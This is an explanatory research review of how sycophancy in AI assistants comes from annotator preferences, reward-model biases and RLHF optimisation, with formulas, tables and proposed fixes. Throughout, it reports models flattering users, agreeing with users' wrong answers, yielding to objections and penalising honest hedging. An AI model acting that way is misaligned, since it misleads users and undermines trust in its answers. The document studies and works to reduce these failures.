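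Whether people choose agreeable answers probably also depends on the subject. Someone who has just read the rules of an investment task has little attachment to a first guess and can lose money if it is wrong. After a quarrel with a friend, people have a reputation or self-image to protect and may never find out who was right. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were keener to consult the chatbot about tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, and less keen when the task involved a moral question. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could have stronger effects on decisions that involve people's identity or ego.

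A third study comes closer to a direct test because it includes a neutral chatbot and asks people to choose. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the one-third expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

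The question people are asked may therefore affect the result. Many people chose the chatbot that made them feel understood when asked which one they would like to keep talking to, but people did not rate supportive chats higher when asked how useful a chat about a decision had been. If this holds for annotators, asking them to pick the more useful answer should produce less sycophantic data than asking them to pick the answer they like better. None of these studies tested this by giving people the same pair of answers and changing only the question.

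Annotators also differ from the participants in both main experiments because they usually have no personal quarrel to defend and no money that depends on the advice. They are most like the people who read a stranger's story and imagined being its author, since many annotators try to choose on behalf of the user. Those readers had nothing at stake, and they still rated approval 0.64 to 0.90 points higher than criticism.

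## Tests of reward models with controlled changes to the answer

A reward model doesn't necessarily share the preferences of the people whose choices it learned from. Since it can score any text, researchers can test it by changing one quality of an answer, keeping the rest as similar as possible, and comparing the scores of the two versions. For the user with a cold, they could compare the scores of the curt correction and a warm version of it. If they also ask people to choose between the two, they can see whether the model favours warmth more than people do.

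### Five changes to the same answer

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used this method to study five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. It used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, and those for vagueness were about research on language technology. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

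GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to add the feature. Rewriting can also change other things by accident, for example by making the text more polished. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the text again to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Accidental changes that both rewrites share should then have little effect on the comparison.

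The researchers scored the pairs with four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference datasets. Three people from the recruitment site Prolific judged each pair and briefly explained their choices. The vagueness questions required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs instead.

Reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while a majority of the human judges chose it in 33.7% of pairs. The models also favoured the vaguer version in about 61% of cases, far more often than people did. In one pair about research on clarifying questions, people preferred an answer with technical details, but the models favoured an overview that mentioned many topics without explaining any. The models and people agreed on structure, and the models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time.

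Reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, which is close to chance. People disliked the jargon and chose that version only 20.9% of the time.

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate ranged from about 13% for structure to over 50% for jargon and vagueness.

### The separate result for sycophancy

People chose the more agreeable version about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than that, whereas the language models acting as judges favoured it. This experiment therefore gives no sign that reward models exaggerate people's preference for agreement.

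Even so, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. Much of this disagreement probably comes from noise in the human votes. Agreement among the three judges averaged 74.1% on these pairs, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people flipping coins would average 75%. If the judges had no shared preference, even an excellent reward model could not have predicted the majority much better than chance. Agreement on the length pairs was lower still (71.9%), so the overall disagreement rate of 39.4% also contains a lot of noise.

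GPT-4o was instructed to make the answer more agreeable without overdoing it, for instance by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language. An example answer about exercise flatters the user by calling their question "insightful", but there is no false belief for the answer to endorse. The test therefore mixes pleasant wording with agreement and isolates neither the affect heuristic nor the confirmation heuristic. The judges also had little personal reason to defend the opinions they read, because a language model had invented them.

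### How a reward model can acquire a taste that people lack

The researchers also calculated how strongly the amount of each feature in an answer correlated with being chosen. A correlation of +1 means the feature perfectly predicted a win, −1 means it perfectly predicted a loss, and 0 means there was no linear relationship. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so the model favoured the altered answers and people leaned slightly against them. These averages do not show the result for sycophancy alone.

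To find out where the difference came from, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data. When only one answer was structured as a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. Annotators seem to have slightly favoured jargon in the training data, but the judges on Prolific mostly chose the answer without it when jargon was the main difference.

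One likely explanation is that features occur together in ordinary answers. A more knowledgeable answer may contain both more accurate information and more technical terms. Even if annotators choose it for its accuracy, a reward model can learn to reward the terms, which are easier to detect. It could then give a high score to an answer that has the terms without the knowledge. A reward model can thus exaggerate a weak preference, or acquire one that the annotators never had. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the same could happen with agreement. Asking annotators whether they like being agreed with would not reveal the problem.

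However, the people who judged the altered answers were not the annotators who had labelled the training data, so some of the difference could come from differences in the two groups' tastes or instructions.

A reward model can also acquire a preference from very few examples. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with about 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback, after removing every answer that contained the format they were testing. They then added pairs in which the two answers differed only in format and the formatted one was always marked as preferred. When pairs with lists made up 0.14% of the data, or about 100 comparisons, the trained reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5%. At 0.7%, or about 500 comparisons, it rose to 77.5%. Adding 0.7% of pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

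The added pairs were unusually easy to learn from because the answers in each pair differed only in format, the same format always won, and no other examples in the dataset favoured the opposite choice. Real annotators are less consistent, and the answers they compare differ in many ways at once. Formatting is also much easier to recognise than flattery or unwarranted agreement. The experiment shows that a bias in a small part of a dataset can matter, but it does not show that 100 flattering pairs would make a reward model sycophantic.

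### Counterexamples as a repair

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also used controlled changes to repair the reward models. The researchers found training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner as the preferred answer. In some of the new pairs, for example, a plain answer beat one full of jargon. The researchers then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these counterexamples for each feature, in some cases mixed with ordinary Chatbot Arena comparisons.

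The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the change in conflict with people.

| Feature | Change in how often the models chose the altered answer | Change in conflict with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
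| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

The average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Almost all of the drop came from jargon and vagueness, the only two features with a statistically clear improvement. The repair barely changed scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. When the researchers combined counterexamples for length, jargon and vagueness, the models' preference for jargon fell to just over 23%, close to the human preference of 20.9%.

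It is unclear whether the repair had any effect on sycophancy. The confidence interval for the 7.9-point drop runs from a drop of 22.8 points to a rise of 6.9. Sycophancy had 500 counterexamples, fewer than the other features, so the weak effect does not prove that it is harder to train out.

The researchers attribute the slight rise in conflict over sycophancy to overcorrection, because the reward models had already favoured agreement less than people did. But matching people is a questionable goal here, because if people reward unwarranted agreement, a reward model that stops doing so will disagree with them more often. Telling overcorrection from improvement requires questions with known answers.

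### Agreement with a user's wrong answer

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on such questions. Three were from Skywork's second generation, including the model that then led the RewardBench 2 ranking. Another was from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the last was an older model based on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model. The questions covered general knowledge, academic subjects, reasoning and school mathematics.

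To test for sycophancy, the researchers changed the user's message but not the possible answers. The user asked a question and added "I think the answer is", followed by one of the options. The reward model then scored short replies that each stated one option as the answer. The replies gave no reasons and used no friendly phrases, so length, detail and warmth could not explain the result. This design avoids a weakness in the test of Claude 2's preference model, which compared polished sycophantic paragraphs with one-line corrections.

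Fein and colleagues counted only questions for which the reward model scored the correct option highest when the user made no suggestion. Ideally, the model should still score that option highest whether the user suggests it or a wrong one.

| Reward model | Agreed when the user was wrong | Agreed when the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
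| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

When the user suggested a wrong answer, even the best model agreed almost a quarter of the time. The second column helps to distinguish deference from confusion. The AllenAI model accepted almost all correct suggestions and most wrong ones, so it evidently gave the user's opinion great weight. DeBERTa agreed about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. It had chosen the right option for all of these questions on its own, yet when the user suggested that same option, it chose a different one about 40% of the time. The added sentence seems to have disrupted its scoring in ways that have little to do with sycophancy.

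A reward model can get a question right by guessing, so selecting the questions it gets right does not guarantee that it can answer them reliably. With four options, random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and a model that has guessed has less basis for rejecting a user's wrong suggestion. This may help to explain why all five models followed wrong suggestions more often on the mathematics questions, where a bare answer shows no working to check, than on PlausibleQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The Llama version of Skywork followed them 51.0% of the time on the mathematics questions and 11.7% of the time on PlausibleQA.

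The study did not include human judgments of the same replies. It can show that reward models favour a user's mistake over an answer they otherwise rank first, but not whether they learned this from annotators with a confirmation heuristic. An annotator who can't solve the problem might also take the user's suggestion as evidence of the right answer.

### The penalty for admitting doubt

The same researchers tested overconfidence by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. They reasoned that a reward model should prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged correct one, and either of these to a wrong one. Among wrong answers, it should prefer the hedged one, since misplaced confidence makes an error worse.

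The models generally scored a wrong answer higher when it was not hedged. On the mathematics questions, the four newer models gave the hedged version of a wrong answer the higher score in only 0.7% to 5.6% of cases. The AllenAI model was an exception on PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

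Even on the mathematics questions they got wrong, the four newer models preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged one at least 99% of the time. A preference for confident answers can be reasonable when a model has identified the right one, but these models' preference depended little on whether they had done so.

This resembles how crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment overlooked errors in assertive answers. The comparison is limited because Fein and colleagues used one fixed phrase and very short replies. Real expressions of doubt often specify what is uncertain and why.

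### Removing a bias from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining the models. Before a reward model scores an answer, it converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. For a feature such as hedging, the researchers averaged the hidden states for hedged answers and, separately, for direct versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of hidden states that roughly corresponds to hedging.

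They then removed this direction from the hidden state of every new answer. If h is the hidden state and p is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, the corrected state is

h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p. Subtracting that amount leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged, and the reward model calculates its score from what remains. Fein and colleagues call the method mechanistic reward shaping.

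The method reduced the average loss of accuracy when a correct answer was hedged from 22.6 points to nearly zero, and every model ended within four points of zero. When a model could identify the correct answer, it still tended to prefer the direct version over the hedged one.

The method also reduced length bias, which differed between older and newer models. DeBERTa chose a correct solution to a mathematics problem over a wrong one 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was long, but only 49.5% of the time when it was concise. Training against a bias can create the opposite one. The developers of the newer models had tried to remove the preference for long answers, and these models did worse when the correct solution was long. The AllenAI model's accuracy was 81.2% for concise solutions and 56.2% for long ones, and the method raised its accuracy on long solutions to 75.5%.

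The third target was position bias, in which a reward model favours an option because of its place in a list. The method reduced this bias in some models but did not eliminate it. With all three corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The correction did not remove sycophancy. In the Qwen 8B version of Skywork, it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions on one set of reasoning questions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced agreement from 57.0% to 16.8% when the model was originally wrong and the user was right. On the mathematics questions, it made the AllenAI model follow wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%).

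This trade-off is expected if the hidden state does not separate deference from justified agreement. A hedge can be identified from the wording alone, but identifying unwarranted agreement requires knowing whether the user is right. Subtracting agreement in general also removes useful information, since a user's suggestion can help when the reward model cannot determine the answer. The direction the researchers found was only one candidate, so a more complex correction might still work.

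Fein and colleagues also found that scores varied weakly with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models. They think this bias is also entangled with the content of answers and unsuitable for such a simple correction.

### Whether pleasant words raise the score

None of these tests measures the affect heuristic directly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a more relevant experiment. Ten reward models scored single-token answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, which includes all the words, word fragments and symbols it treats as units. Vocabularies ranged from roughly 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

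The researchers measured emotional value with two dictionaries in which experts had rated words as positive or negative. Positive words scored higher, and an equal increase in emotional value tended to raise the score more among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models.

Christian and colleagues point out that a positive word is a better answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. When they asked about the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, so the models do not reward pleasant words regardless of the question. The difference in slope also reversed on average, although only five of the ten models showed it.

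A small reward model based on Gemma 2 scored "miraculous" above "miracle", even though the noun fits the question better, which looks more like an affect heuristic. The same model ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top, while another from the same developer, based on Llama 3.2, favoured "freedom" and "opportunity". Both are among the four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which were all trained on the same Skywork data. The difference between them must therefore come partly from something other than the annotators' choices, such as the language models they were built on. Christian and colleagues also found that common words tended to score higher, which they suspect is a remnant of pretraining.

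Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of tone by removing emoji, exclamation marks or openings such as "Sure" from full answers and leaving the rest unchanged. Three conventional reward models scored the version with exclamation marks higher in only 28.5% to 38% of cases. They scored the version with emoji higher in 15% to 55% of cases, and the version with an affirmative opening higher in 28.5% to 59.5%. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, chose the more enthusiastic version in over 80% of cases for each feature. People on Chatbot Arena had shown some preference for exclamation marks and affirmative openings, so these reward models do not seem to have exaggerated a human preference for cheerfulness.

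A direct test would compare a reward model's scores for a pleasing answer with flawed reasoning and a plain answer with correct reasoning. No known 2026 experiment does this. The closest materials are in *FIGS* (2026), which contains 50 pairs of equally warm replies to requests for advice. Both replies in a pair have the same opening and reasoning, but one reaches the conclusion that the facts support, while the other endorses the user's view without checking it against the facts. *FIGS* uses these pairs to test whether a judge can recognise sycophancy without penalising warmth.

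Researchers could score the replies with a reward model to see whether it favours the endorsement when the tone is the same. To measure the effect of warmth as well, they would need a plain version of each reply, giving four combinations of tone and conclusion. They could then see whether warmth raises the score of an unsupported conclusion above that of a plain, well-supported one. Asking people to judge the same four replies would show whether the reward model had exaggerated their preference.

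## How training enlarges a small bias in the labels

A reward model's bias towards agreement affects users only if training carries it into the policy's answers, because users see those answers and not the reward model's scores. Sharma and colleagues found that optimising for Claude 2's reward model made some forms of sycophancy more common and others less common. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which optimisation makes a model more sycophantic and connect them to annotators' choices.

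The analysis covers prompts in which the user states or implies a false claim. Every possible answer either agrees with the claim (A = 1) or corrects it (A = 0). A policy's sycophancy is its average probability of agreeing across these prompts.

### What the training maximises

Developers want the policy to score highly, but they also want it to stay close to the model they started with, called the base model here. A policy that moves too far may find odd texts that the reward model happens to overrate. Training therefore maximises

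average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, base model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the base model's and is zero when they are identical. A larger β increases the optimisation pressure by reducing the penalty for departing from the base model. This β is unrelated to the one Horter and colleagues use to describe how consistently people choose.

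The policy that maximises this quantity has a simple form. For a given prompt,

new probability of an answer = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the sum of base probability × e^(β × reward) over all possible answers, and dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised form, training makes high-scoring answers more common and low-scoring ones rarer, but an answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero however high its score.

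### When agreement increases

To get the new probability of agreement, add up the new probabilities of all agreeing answers. This gives E[A e^(βr)] / Z, where r is the reward, E is an average over the base model's answers, and Z is E[e^(βr)]. Subtracting the old probability, E[A], leaves

change in agreement = (E[A e^(βr)] − E[A] E[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(βr) than corrections. Z is always positive, so agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive.

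Under weak pressure, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr. The formula then reduces to

change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

Here p is the base model's probability of agreeing, and the reward gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. The first small step of training increases agreement if the gap is positive and reduces it if the gap is negative.

Strong pressure can reverse the shift toward agreement, because the exponential gives the highest scores ever more weight. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% are so good that they score 3. Agreeing answers then score higher on average. If the base model agrees 30% of the time, agreement rises to 49% at β = 1, then falls to 39% at β = 2 and 9% at β = 3, where the rare excellent corrections make up most of the output.

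Something similar may have happened in the best-of-N test by Sharma and colleagues. Best-of-N keeps only the top-scoring answer, so an unusually good correction could have won even if agreeing answers scored higher on average. Alternatively, corrections may have scored higher on average on those prompts.

### A worked example

Suppose the base model agrees 30% of the time with the user who believes that antibiotics will shorten her cold, and 60% of annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, by the Bradley–Terry formula.

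Since e^0.405 is 1.5, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The base model's odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. At β = 1 they become 0.64, a probability of 39%. The approximation for weak pressure gives a rise of 8.5 percentage points, close to the actual 9.1.

The table shows how often the policy agrees in this case and in two variations.

| Optimisation pressure | Base rate 30%, annotators prefer agreement 60:40 | Base rate 1%, annotators prefer agreement 60:40 | Base rate 30%, annotators prefer correction 60:40 |
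|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (base model) | 30% | 1% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 39% | 1.5% | 22% |
| β = 5 | 76% | 7% | 5% |
| β = 10 | 96% | 37% | 0.7% |

At β = 10, the policy agrees 96% of the time, although 40% of annotators preferred the correction. The reward model has learned the annotators' preferences accurately. The excess agreement comes from maximising the score, which favours the more popular answer however many people disliked it.

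The model's initial rate of agreeing with false claims matters as much as the annotators' bias. A model that almost never agrees with false claims at the start remains fairly safe at β = 5, even with the same annotators, so earlier training affects how much harm a biased reward can do. If annotators instead prefer corrections by the same margin, training reduces sycophancy just as efficiently.

The effect of these values of β depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so we cannot apply the percentages to a commercial assistant without knowing its β and the scale of its scores.

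Best-of-N selection depends only on how the scores rank the answers, not on how far apart the scores are. Shapira and colleagues show that it changes agreement by N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where A indicates whether an answer agrees with the user and U is the share of the base model's answers that it outscores. If 70% of the base model's answers are corrections and every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correction, best-of-4 returns a correction only when all four draws are corrections. This happens 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the time, so agreement rises from 30% to 76% however small the score gap is.

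Real scores also vary for other reasons, such as clarity and length. If scores within each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a gap of 0.405 would raise agreement under best-of-4 to only about 39%. A small bias therefore does the most harm when the candidate answers are otherwise about equally good.

### From annotators' choices to a reward gap

So far the reward gap has come from a single preference share. With many different answers, Shapira and colleagues define the annotators' bias for a prompt by considering every pair of one agreeing answer and one correction. If P is the share of annotators who would choose the agreeing answer in a pair, then

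bias = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

The average weights each pair by how likely the base model is to produce those two answers. It excludes pairs in which both answers agree with the user or both correct the user, because these pairs don't show whether people prefer agreement to correction.

Their main result about labels is that the reward gap equals this bias exactly if the reward model has unlimited data and capacity and people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula, meaning that one score per answer reproduces every preference share. This is because a reward model that fits each pair perfectly learns a score difference of ln(P / (1 − P)), and averaging these differences gives the reward gap.

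The average uses log-odds instead of percentages, so the gap can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are +0.405 for the ordinary answers and −4.6 for the absurd ones, and their weighted average is about −0.09.

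An auditor who looked only at average scores would see this negative gap and wrongly predict that training reduces agreement. With a base rate of 30%, agreement falls only while β is below about 0.1. Stronger training soon eliminates the absurd answers and promotes the ordinary agreeable ones, and at β = 1 agreement has risen to 37%.

Human preferences also rarely fit one scale perfectly. People may judge one pair of answers by accuracy and another by tone, so that no set of scores reproduces all their choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the bias is +0.316 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.066. They also prove a limit on the effect of such misfits. For example, if all preference shares and predictions lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.405 guarantees a positive gap as long as the reward model's predictions for these pairs are off by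 less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

None of this explains why annotators would prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues mention supportiveness and shared beliefs as possible reasons. They conjecture that sycophancy should be worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because that person is likely to hold the belief in the prompt. This is a specific version of the question Lambert credits to Schulman. Testing it would help evaluate the confirmation heuristic, but they did not do so. The weak preference for agreement in Community Alignment is consistent with the conjecture but does not confirm it.

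Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same mathematics to a cause closer to the affect heuristic. They suggest that annotators under sustained stress, for instance after reading many accounts of abuse, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. In their illustration, a fifth of the judgements come from people in this state, who choose the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often. This moves an even preference to 53% and creates a score difference of 0.12. At β = 5, this difference raises the share of comforting answers from 30% to 44%.

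Under these assumed numbers, a minority of annotators could have a noticeable effect, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no measurements of annotators' emotions or choices. Most of the evidence of psychological strain that they cite comes from content moderation, and they acknowledge that little is known about people who compare answers.

### Reward gaps in three public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward gaps occur in three public reward models trained on human comparisons: one based on DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), one based on OpenLLaMA (3 billion), and Beaver (7 billion). They took their prompts from the question sets that Sharma and colleagues had released, including TruthfulQA and TriviaQA.

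The researchers put pressure on the assistant in two ways. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but admitted to being unsure. For example, one user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and said they thought it could. In other prompts, the assistant had already answered, and the user objected and asked if it was sure.

For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under a hidden instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put factual accuracy first. Three reward models scored all 128 answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average. This share was similar across reward models and question sets, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

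Corrections therefore had the higher average on most prompts. Training can still increase agreement with false claims on the other prompts. Suppose 35% of prompts had a gap of +0.405, the rest had a gap of −0.405, and the base model agreed 30% of the time on all of them. At β = 5, the policy would agree with 76% of the false claims in the first group and 5% in the second. Overall agreement would still be about 30%, so a developer who tracked only the average would miss the increase in the first group.

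The hidden instructions may have changed the answers' style as well as their agreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that the supportive answers could also be more encouraging or assertive, and the study did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the measured gap could therefore be a preference for style, as in the test of Claude 2's preference model. Fein and colleagues found a similar pattern with bare one-line replies, where style could not explain it.

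Some of the prompts contain no false claim. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. In one of the prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer. Preferring agreement in such cases isn't a mistake, so the share of prompts with a harmful gap may be lower than the reported figure.

The second experiment tested whether the gap predicts how optimisation changes agreement. The researchers split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, sampled answers from a different model, a version of Llama 3 without RLHF, and applied best-of-N with the same reward model. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap, as the theory predicts.

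This is a fair test of one step in the argument. A reward gap measured on artificial answers from one model predicted the direction of change in ordinary answers from another. But the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the answers, so some success was to be expected. They also started from finished reward models and did not measure the annotators' bias on these prompts, so only the proof supports the step from human choices to the reward gap.

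The study also compared the Llama model with an existing version trained with reinforcement learning, which agreed with users more often. This is less direct evidence for the theory, because the reward used to train that version may not have resembled the study's three reward models.

### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

If the reward gap drives the increase, developers could remove the increase by lowering the score of agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues propose the corrected reward

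corrected reward = reward − λ × A, on prompts with a false claim

and derive the smallest penalty λ that prevents an increase:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average e^(βr) of agreeing answers / average e^(βr) of corrections)

If this number is negative, training would not have increased agreement, and the penalty is zero. In the worked example, λ equals the reward gap of 0.405 at every β. The policy then agrees with the user 30% of the time, like the base model, no matter how strong the optimisation is.

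The penalty guarantees that the new policy agrees with the false claim no more often than the base model did, and that it is the closest such policy, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would have produced. It makes all agreeing answers less likely by the same factor, so training can still favour the clearer of two corrections, or the clearer of two agreeing answers, as it would have without the penalty.

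But preventing an increase doesn't reduce existing agreement, so a base model that agrees with 80% of false claims may continue to do so. Calculating a separate λ for each prompt also takes too much computation for large-scale training, so Shapira and colleagues describe a version with a single λ for all false claims. This version keeps average agreement from rising, although agreement with particular claims may still rise.

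The penalty also requires the developer to know which claims are false. If it were applied to every prompt, it would punish the assistant for confirming that the Earth orbits the sun. Fein and colleagues had the same problem when their correction also removed some justified agreement. For contested claims, or a user's account of one side of a family quarrel, the developer may have no correct answer to check against when deciding whether to apply the penalty.

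Agreement is also hard to detect. An answer can support a false claim openly, by stating it, or subtly, by selecting only the facts that favour it. Suppose the detector in the worked example recognises open agreement but misses subtle agreement, and each makes up half of the agreeing answers before training. At β = 5, training still raises total agreement from 30% to about 65%, and it shifts the policy towards subtle agreement, which now makes up nearly nine in ten of the agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues likewise warn that optimisation may exploit a detector's systematic errors.

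They did not test the penalty in an experiment. The closest evidence is in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), for which Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to find markers of sycophancy inside a reward model. Subtracting a penalty for those markers made several open models less sycophantic. This suggests that a detector can be useful, but it does not show that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of an assistant's other qualities than a cruder penalty does.

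### Where the idealised account breaks down

Shapira and colleagues assume that training reaches the exact optimum of its objective. Real reward models learn from limited data, and training usually stops before that point, so the percentages in the worked example illustrate a tendency and are not a forecast. Treating agreement as all or nothing is also a simplification, because an answer can accept that the user feels terrible, question the antibiotics and still help her prepare for the appointment.

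More seriously, the analysis treats each prompt separately, but what a real model learns from one kind of comparison can affect its behaviour in quite different conversations.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B gave in to users' objections more often after its developers trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts the policy using pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly and had a user object to each answer. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

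The pairs used to train OLMo 3 contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. Among roughly 260,000 pairs, the researchers found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and in those both the chosen and rejected answers did what the user asked. No person had picked the chosen answers. In about half the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when a user objected. By learning to write more like the large model and less like the small one, OLMo 3 apparently also became more likely to give in.

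Blank and colleagues then swapped the labels on these pairs, so that the small model's answer was always the preferred one. The model trained on the swapped pairs gave in only 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% for the one trained on the original labels. They also trained 15 versions, each on answers from a different pair of models. The log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in how often the trained versions gave in.

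The reversal agrees with the mathematics, since the direction of the preference determined the direction of the change. It also means that an increase in a model's sycophancy during preference training does not prove that anyone, human or machine, preferred sycophantic answers. Human annotators might cause a similar effect by choosing better-written answers from a model that also happened to be more deferential.

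Yang and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 7B before and after DPO and found a much smaller effect. When a user disputed correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, the model gave in 60.5% of the time before DPO and 63.8% after. The high starting rate is not enough to explain the smaller effect, because the odds of giving in rose by a factor of only 1.15, compared with about 3.5 in Blank and colleagues' test. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful objections, some with invented citations, whereas Blank and colleagues used a single objection. The measured effect of the same preference training on sycophancy can therefore be large or small, depending on how forcefully the user objects.

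## Rewards learned from users' hearts and thumbs

Shapira and colleagues studied reward models trained on annotators' comparisons. A company with a popular chatbot can also learn a reward from its users' reactions to answers. Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots this way and described the results.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) argue for learning rewards from users' reactions. Annotators follow the developer's guidelines, so their choices may not match what ordinary users want. The researchers added a reward based on heart emoji and tested the resulting models on users of the Meta AI chatbot. They varied the weight of this reward and kept the other weights fixed, so their experiment shows fairly directly how users' reactions can change an assistant.

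### From hearts to a reward model

Users of Meta AI could press and hold an answer to mark it with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. They did this for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. A random sample of a million messages would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so Han and colleagues selected more of the marked messages to bring the total to 100,000, or 10% of their million training examples.

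Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 if the user had left a heart or 0 if not. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability of a heart and called the result P[Love].

A label of 0 means only that the user left no heart, not that they disliked the answer. Someone who asks for a recipe will usually leave no heart, whether the recipe is good or bad. The examples also come from different conversations, so P[Love] can partly predict hearts from the situation. For example, a user who has just thanked the chatbot may leave a heart whatever it replies.

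Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from such unpaired examples, using Anthropic's helpfulness data. They kept one random answer from each pair and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers predicted annotators' choices only 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs, so the unpaired format is not a serious obstacle. But the annotators had compared two answers to the same prompt, whereas users give hearts without making that comparison.

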